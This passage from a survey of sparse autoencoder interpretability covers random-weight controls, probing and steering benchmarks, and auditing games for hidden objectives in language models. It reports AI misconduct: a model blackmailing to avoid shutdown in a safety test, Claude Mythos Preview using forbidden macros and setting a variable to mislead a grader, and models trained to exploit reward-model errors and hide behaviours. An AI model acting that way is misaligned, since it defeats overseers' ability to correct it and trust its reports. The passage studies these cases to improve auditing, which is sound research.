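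The latents trained on noise had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. High entropy with an accurate description is a better sign, and some latents of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both. In the untrained versions, descriptions generally got worse as latents covered more tokens.

The experiment therefore suggests that the average description score is weak evidence of learned features. An early version of the paper went further, suggesting that autoencoders give limited insight into what a model computes, but the current version states that the result does not imply this.

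### Why random weights preserve readable patterns

Text has a structure of its own, and a random network passes much of it on. Suppose an activation vector is a sparse sum of atoms, and a layer multiplies it by a matrix W:

W(*z*₁**d**₁ + … + *z*ₖ**d**ₖ) = *z*₁(W**d**₁) + … + *z*ₖ(W**d**ₖ)

The code is the same as before, and only the atoms have changed. A random matrix also roughly preserves angles. With 512 outputs and suitably scaled weights, two perpendicular unit vectors typically end up with a dot product of about 0.04, so the new atoms are still easy to tell apart.

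Real layers also contain non-linear functions, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and pure noise through a small random MLP. Before the MLP, the sparse data had much sparser codes than the noise. Afterwards, both had fairly sparse codes, and the difference was small. Random layers may therefore create sparsity as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers. Their noise control suggests that sparsity created by the layers is not enough to produce readable latents, and that each word also needs a consistent vector.

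A latent for the token "papers" in an untrained network can therefore correctly describe a recurring pattern in the network's activations. The pattern comes from the text rather than from training.

### Replies and a test of geometry

Bricken and colleagues had already run a control of this kind in 2023, on a one-layer model with random weights. Many latents responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts such as computer code, and the team could not interpret them sensibly. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

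Commenters in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* used this earlier result to play down the new one. One argued that single-token latents explain the similar scores, because "active on this token" is the easiest description for a language model to test. Heap and colleagues' entropy results fit this explanation. A stricter score would measure how much better a description predicts a latent's activity than the latent's most common token does.

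Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a difference that does not depend on descriptions. They compared autoencoders that the research group EleutherAI had trained, with one recipe and the same data, on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialised copy. For each atom of length one they computed its leverage,

*h*ᵢ = **d**ᵢᵀ(DᵀD)⁻¹**d**ᵢ

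which is 1 if the other atoms cannot reproduce the direction at all, and close to 0 if they crowd around it. For *m* atoms in *d* dimensions, the ratio

R = *d* / (*m*(*m* − *d*)) × (1/*h*₁ + … + 1/*h*ₘ − *m*)

is 1 when all atoms have the same leverage and higher when they do not. Three atoms in a plane at 120 degrees to each other each have a leverage of 2/3, so R is 1. If two of the atoms are (1, 0) and the third is (0, 1), the leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and R is 1.33.

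On the random copy, R was between 1.004 and 1.007, close to the value for random directions. On the trained model, R was higher in all ten layers and was 1.032 in the deepest. The dictionaries therefore reflect something the network learned, although an uneven spread of atoms does not show that the atoms match the network's features. This result comes from one pair of models. Borobia and colleagues note that the ratio includes dead latents. If more latents died on the random copy and stayed near their random starting directions, that alone would pull R towards 1.

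### Freezing parts of the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network trained and restricted the autoencoder instead. Their main tests used the middle of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms stay at random values, and the encoder learns.
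- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay at random values, and the thresholds and atoms learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

With BatchTopK and an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Editing |
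|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing is the sparse probing test described earlier, and editing is the RAVEL test. Guessing scores 0.5 on both probing and a separate description test. On the description test, the fully trained latents averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen ones 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

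No single restricted version comes close to full training on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match full training, but they report the best restricted version for each measure in their headline figures. Full training was significantly better in 41 of the 60 probing and editing comparisons across three layers of two language models, even with only three seeds.

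The soft-frozen version, which did best on descriptions and editing, is also a weak control. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction still has a component of length 0.6 that training can point anywhere. It can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature, whereas the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach about 0.09. Even a small learned component makes a large difference to explained variance, which was 0.69 when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, compared with 0.43 for completely frozen atoms drawn from the same distribution.

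The frozen decoder has a different weakness as a control. Its encoder was still trained, and the encoder determines when a latent is active, which is what probing and descriptions depend on. Freezing the encoder tests readability more cleanly, and readability fell in that case. The frozen encoder still scored 0.64 on probing, so selecting the best latent from a wide dictionary gives a score well above guessing even if every encoder direction is random.

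RAVEL scores edits by averaging how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma 2 and a layer of Llama 3 8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained one, so the test was uninformative in those layers. In the middle layer of Gemma 2, the version with the frozen decoder exceeded 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the fully trained one.

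Korznikov and colleagues conclude in their discussion that passing the usual tests is not enough to show that a dictionary is meaningful. These results support that conclusion, but they do not show that trained dictionaries are wrong.

### Features missed in artificial data

The paper's artificial data provide better evidence that autoencoders can learn wrong dictionaries. Each vector had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 random features. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three features (with a cosine similarity above 0.8). JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the task was solvable.

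When some features were much rarer than others, each of the four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features. The other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. These three dictionaries describe a typical vector better than the low count suggests, because the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all occurrences at the frequencies used. However, they are nearly useless for finding a rare feature, and this cannot be seen from their explained variance.

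TopK outperformed its frozen versions on simple data but not on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues infer that it succeeded only because the data were simple. But the rest of their paper suggests that the scores used on real activations may be too insensitive to reveal an advantage.

None of these experiments supports the conclusion that language models lack the features autoencoders are meant to find. Three of the four designs missed most of the features built into the artificial data, so failing to find features in a language model is poor evidence that it lacks them.

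### Random baselines for other measures

Agreement between seeds needs a random baseline too. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares every stability score with that of random dictionaries. After short training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5 per cent of the random level.

Researchers can also decide in advance what would count as beating a random dictionary, which prevents them from later choosing whichever baseline or measure suits their argument. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents, weighted by their rarity, to match items such as statements in two formal proof languages. It would keep the claim in its title only if the trained dictionary significantly outperformed a random one of equal width and sparsity on at least 12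 of 16 tests. If the two were within noise of each other on at least eight, it would credit the rarity weighting instead.

### The same control for a self-organising map

For a self-organising map, the matching control is to train the same map on an untrained copy of the network:

1. Make several copies of the network and replace each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance.
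2. Record the same layer's activations on the same inputs, and train a map with the same scaling, grid and radius schedule.
3. Score each labelled concept on each map, and subtract the score of random groups of equal size.
4. Compare what remains with the result for the trained network.

In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) ran a version of this control on the image classifier AlexNet. They trained a 20-by-20 map on the last layer before the output, using 50,000 photographs, then tested it with 240 pictures of animals and objects. Nodes that responded more to animals formed large regions, as did nodes that responded more to things that are big in the real world.

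Neither pattern appeared in maps trained on the same layer of an untrained AlexNet or on raw pixels, or in a map with random prototypes. The large regions therefore depend on what the network learned, not only on the photographs and the map's training. An untrained network could still contain weaker information about animals that the map misses, because a map mainly follows the directions in which activations vary most.

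Doshi and Konkle wanted to explain the layout of the human visual cortex, so they compared patterns across the map and did not test whether people could name its nodes. Nobody appears to have run the control on a map of a text classifier or a language model. It would be particularly useful for d'Aquin's network trained on painters' biographies. An untrained copy would give each word a random vector, but biographies with many words in common would still have similar averages, so painters from Antwerp, who stood out in the embedding layer, might stand out without any training. Painters from Florence stood out in the last layer before the output, and the control would show whether that depended on what the network had learned about museums.

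## Labelled tasks, supervised baselines and audits

A dictionary can be tested on practical tasks, such as flagging harmful requests or making a model talk about a chosen topic. These tasks usually come with labelled examples, so simpler methods can also be used, and they have performed better in several large comparisons since 2025. Some researchers reply that sparse autoencoders are for finding things that nobody has labelled. Investigators test this claim in audits, where they look for hidden behaviour in a language model.

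### Directions learned from labels

The simplest method that uses labels is difference-in-means:

**w** = (mean of the vectors with the concept) − (mean of the vectors without it)

The dot product **w**·**a** then scores a new activation vector **a**. The earlier example used the four points (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 2). If the labels mark the two points where the weaker feature is present, the mean of those points is (2, 2) and the mean of the other two is (2, 0), so **w** is (0, 2), which is exactly that feature's direction.

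A logistic probe turns the score into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w**·**a** + *b*)))

Training adjusts **w** and *b* to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). The probe and the difference of means give different directions when features are correlated. Suppose the stronger feature is present in three quarters of the texts with the concept and in one quarter of the others. The mean is (3, 2) for texts with the concept and (1, 0) for the others, so the difference is (2, 2). Along this direction, a text at (4, 0), which lacks the concept, scores 8, while a text at (0, 2), which has it, scores 4. A probe can put all its weight on the second coordinate and separate the texts perfectly.

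Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes:

**a** ← **a** + α**w**

The number α sets the strength. Steering with a latent uses its decoder direction as **w**. Some researchers instead fix the latent's value at α and keep the part of the vector that the autoencoder did not reconstruct. This adds (α − *z*ᵢ)**d**ᵢ to the vector, so the change is smaller where the latent is already active.

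A supervised probe learns from the task's labels and can choose any direction in the activation space. An autoencoder's latents are fixed before the task is chosen, so one can only select the best existing latent. The same limit applies to the nodes of a self-organising map, although none of the comparisons below includes a map. A latent can therefore be meaningful even if a probe performs better on the task.

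The comparison still matters in practice, because anyone who needs a detector will use whichever method works best, and labels are now cheap. A language model can write 144 labelled examples of a concept for less than a cent. Latents can also be expected to outperform probes when labels are few, because a probe on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has to fit 3,584 weights, whereas choosing one latent out of 16,000 takes only 14 bits of information. If the dictionary contains the right latent, a handful of examples should be enough to find it.

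### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, at two layers each. For each layer, 500 concepts were sampled from the automated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept supposedly had its own latent. The supervised methods were trained on 144 texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. The test texts for detection included difficult negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

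For steering, the models answered ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a single 0 scores 0. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
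|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

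The latents did worse than difference-in-means at detection mostly because of their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to pick the latent, its score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90 per cent of the gap. They acknowledge that the descriptions lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. However, a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored almost the same, so the detection test was fairly easy and 0.917 is not an impressive result.

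Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The logistic probe, one of the best detectors, was among the worst at steering. This is probably because a probe's direction, like an autoencoder's encoder directions, tilts away from correlated features. The tilt helps detect a concept, but the activations move in a different direction when the concept appears.

Difference-in-means steered slightly better than latents, winning 59 per cent of direct comparisons (with ties counted as half). Prompting did far better than both, but that gap is weak evidence about the quality of the directions, because Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions, such as requests to mention a topic.

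### Better labels for the same latents

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe their work as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the automated descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, using an F1 score adjusted for how common the tag was. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They chose the steering strength separately for each pair.

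On several of the forums, the selected latents steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. Selecting latents without testing their influence on the output made only a modest difference, so latents that matched their tags well also tended to produce the tagged topic.

The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which the dictionary had a good latent. Prompting also scored higher on their simpler concepts, and LoRA might have too. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but a user who starts with a particular concept may not find a latent that steers well towards it.

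### Latents that look alike but steer differently

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that latents with similar examples and output words can affect different answers, which makes it hard to pick one for steering. Two transcoder latents were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass, and both had examples and output words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent fed into later latents for hexadecimal colour codes. When the team asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing that latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

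The team then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different kinds of information. The score is 0 if the right latent always comes first, and a random order would average 0.5:

| Information about each latent | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
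| The same, plus output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus later latents it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The activating texts, which most automated descriptions are based on, were hardly better than guessing. With all three kinds of information, the right latent in a group of four would have an average rank of about 2.1, compared with 2.5 by chance. The improvement is modest and ten groups are a small sample, but the first row gives reason to be cautious about choosing latents by their descriptions.

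Anthropic also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant could blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. One of several latents related to desperation fed into latents for acting on desperation, while the others fed into latents for discussing it. Among these latents, only the first made the model blackmail when strengthened.

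### Scarce, unbalanced and noisy labels

AxBench gave the supervised methods clean, balanced examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for harder conditions in which latents might have an advantage. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players' names, and tested them mainly on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe on them. They compared this probe with methods that used the activation vectors directly, including an ordinary logistic probe and a small neural network.

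The main comparison simulates a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. It tests whether adding latent probes to those methods improves the final result on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the latent probes did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. Adding a method can lower test performance if that method sometimes does best on validation data by chance.

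Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- **Scarce labels:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** between 5 and 95 per cent positive examples.
- **Noisy labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- **Changed inputs:** eight tasks with test texts unlike the training texts, for example in another language.

In the first two conditions, adding latents did not improve average performance at any setting. For noisy labels and changed inputs, validation data would have been misleading, so the team compared one latent probe directly with an ordinary logistic probe. The latent probe did no better with noisy labels and often did worse on changed inputs. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the texts into French, because it was not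 active on the French phrase. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would not have shown this limit.

An earlier study by Anthropic found a slight advantage for latents. It used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used only the last token. When they switched to the highest value on 60 tasks, the latents' share of wins rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then gave the ordinary probes a comparable way of combining tokens, and the share fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe their findings as "substantially more negative" than those in their earlier post.

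These results also count against the argument that a few labels should be enough to pick out the right latent. The dictionaries may often lack a latent that matches the task, or the task may combine too many features for a few latents to capture. Kantamneni and colleagues also raise the possibility that even the true features would give only a mild advantage over a probe. They suggest testing this on small models whose features are known.

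### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an informal account of a similar test on a practically useful task, recognising requests with harmful intent. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, some of which included jailbreaks, and tested the detectors on other datasets with different jailbreaks. Some prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as counting the words in the text.

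An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Around 20 latents together fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a detector with few parts should have less room to fit accidental patterns. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

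Some of the gap arose because the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructions, with no limit on the number of latents, lost 0.002 of AUROC on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With the larger loss, the probe would rank a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one about one time in twenty, instead of less than one time in a thousand.

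Smith and colleagues did find latents useful for checking their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset turned out to contain questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final detectors. The cleanup also improved the data for the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates the latents' contribution.

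The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders less priority. Its own result did not justify this alone, but other groups had reported similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The few successes against good baselines mostly involved narrow tasks with simple concepts. The team argued that if sparse autoencoders were a large step forward for interpretability, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It still expected them to help with exploring unexplained failures.

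The team did not abandon autoencoders. The same account describes a penalty on latents that are active too often, like the one in Gemma Scope 2. The team's later interest in tracing and debugging models also fits the uses it still expected for them in March.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results all come from one kind of task, in which the method has to detect or steer a concept that someone has already named. In the successes they cite, researchers started with a question and used the method to find concepts that answered it. One project looked for concepts that predict which news headlines attract readers. Another asked what a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

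Even a familiar concept can be "unknown" in this sense. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not know beforehand that it predicts clicks. Training a probe for surprise requires labels, whereas a dictionary offers thousands of candidates that the researcher can compare with the number of clicks. Peng, Movva and colleagues do not rule out using latents for known concepts, where they see some recent progress.

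The distinction is sound, and it explains why a dictionary can still be useful even if a probe beats it on a labelled task. But discovery also needs baselines, to check whether a simpler method would have produced the same finding.

Kantamneni and colleagues give two examples of latents that led them to problems in a dataset. In a collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences it flagged despite a "grammatical" label were indeed ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels. In a second collection, for telling human from AI writing, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation scored 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

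The team then found both flaws again with an ordinary logistic probe. It found the first by reading the sentences on which the probe disagreed with the labels, and the second by running the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, where it responded most strongly to punctuation. Both flaws could therefore have been discovered with a simpler tool, although the team already knew what to look for when it tried the probe. Dictionaries do have one advantage here, which is that separate latents can represent several differences between two classes, whereas a probe combines them all into one direction.

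### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet is probably the best-known demonstration of sparse autoencoders. It used dictionaries of up to 34 million latents, one of which represented the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng, Movva and colleagues recall that Anthropic used this latent to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every answer.

The method found the bridge latent without labels, which shows that it can produce recognisable units in a large commercial model. The latent is a weaker example of discovery, because anyone who wants a direction for the bridge can generate examples and take the difference in means. Wu and colleagues use the same bridge to illustrate how they generate their data. A discovery in Peng and Movva's sense would be a latent that answers an open question about the model.

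Such discoveries are harder to make in larger dictionaries. Reading the 12 million live latents of the largest one would take 23 years without a break, at one minute per latent. An investigator therefore has to start from something narrower, such as a puzzling answer, and look only at the latents active for it.

### A blind audit

An auditing game tests this kind of investigation under controlled conditions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They taught it what the errors were, then trained it to exploit some of them, and it also exploited others that the training had not rewarded. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this training, and three found the hidden objective. The teams' techniques included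 sparse autoencoders.

According to a summary by United Nations University, the team that failed could only send prompts to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data. Searching the training data by meaning could sometimes produce results similar to the autoencoder's, according to the same summary.

The game shows that investigators with an autoencoder can uncover an objective that they were not told about. It doesn't show that they needed the autoencoder, because the successful teams had other advantages too. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the restricted team one time in four. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that human auditors cannot replay a game once they know the answer, and that there are too few experts for meaningful statistics. AI agents can start afresh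 each time, so researchers can change one tool and keep everything else the same.

### Audits repeated hundreds of times

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. The agent succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

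The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits using only ordinary conversation. The most effective additional tool, which had a second language model write many varied text openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0 per cent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

The autoencoder tool showed the strongest latents on 50 general prompts, so it could miss a behaviour that appears only in particular situations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because an activation oracle used the same number of general prompts and beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activation vectors, so the agent received sentences instead of lists of latents.

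Tools that examine a model's internals, taken as a group, helped most on models that had learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had been trained less strongly against confessing. On these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models trained on examples of the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could provide relevant evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate signal from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

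### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders replace the list of latents with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the language model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to rebuild the vector. Both learn from the same error:

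loss = average of ‖**a** − reconstruction(text)‖²

The system is an autoencoder with text as the code. The reconstruction error has no usable gradient through the choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each vector and gets a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions. Before reinforcement learning, both copies train on text summaries written by another model. Without that step, some runs drifted into gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode.

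The trained systems explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced this only slightly, so the information seems to lie in their meaning rather than in a hidden code. However, the descriptions often contain false details. One description of a text about Korean history included a source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens. False claims about what the model is "thinking" are harder to check than false claims about the text.

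The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation vector. A sparse autoencoder needs only one pass through a small network and produces no text that could contain made-up claims, although a person or another model may still misread its latents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with natural language autoencoders in an auditing game based on the one by Marks and colleagues. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned of 52 invented biases in reward models and exploited 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of these behaviours. The team trained both types of autoencoder on general data and at the same layer. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded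 in 12 to 15 per cent of audits with natural language autoencoders and in fewer than 3 per cent without them, even with other interpretability tools.

The sparse autoencoder revealed individual biases, such as a latent for chocolate in recipes, but had no latent for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents that described the biases. This seriously limits the argument for using sparse autoencoders for discovery, because in a real audit nobody knows which text to train them on.

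One weakness of the comparison is that the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the biases, whereas the sparse autoencoder learned only from general text. A useful control would be to give the verbaliser activation vectors from an unaltered Haiku and count how often it still mentions reward models. The choice of layer also mattered, since natural language autoencoders trained at a later layer named individual biases but not their common cause. When the agents could search the pretraining documents, the search alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

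### Audits before release

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one task, Mythos Preview used macros although the task's rules did not allow them, then set a variable to indicate that it had used none. Its visible output contained no reasoning about this, but the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations referred to the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

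Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. This flagged 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. With 50 descriptions per transcript, even rare errors can inflate the count. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5 per cent of transcripts would be flagged. The error rate seems to be lower than that in ordinary conversations, but may not be on benchmark problems, which look like tests. The share of flagged transcripts also rose and fell as expected when the team steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, which is better evidence that the measure tracks something in the model.

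Sparse latents also helped to check a finding about Opus 4.6, which computed 491 as the answer to a sum, received 492 from a deliberately faulty tool, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer in advance and relied on it. The team then traced the influence of individual latents and found that a latent for numbers ending in 91 had more influence than a latent for numbers ending in 92. A description of one vector can suggest this explanation, but it cannot show which earlier tokens or latents produced the answer.

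The most useful case for Anthropic's developers may have involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker well before the answer began. This led the team to suspect that some training examples had a question translated into English but an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. The tool helped here, but the case doesn't show that a simpler one would have failed. If someone had thought to search for training examples with the question and answer in different languages, they would probably have found the same fault.
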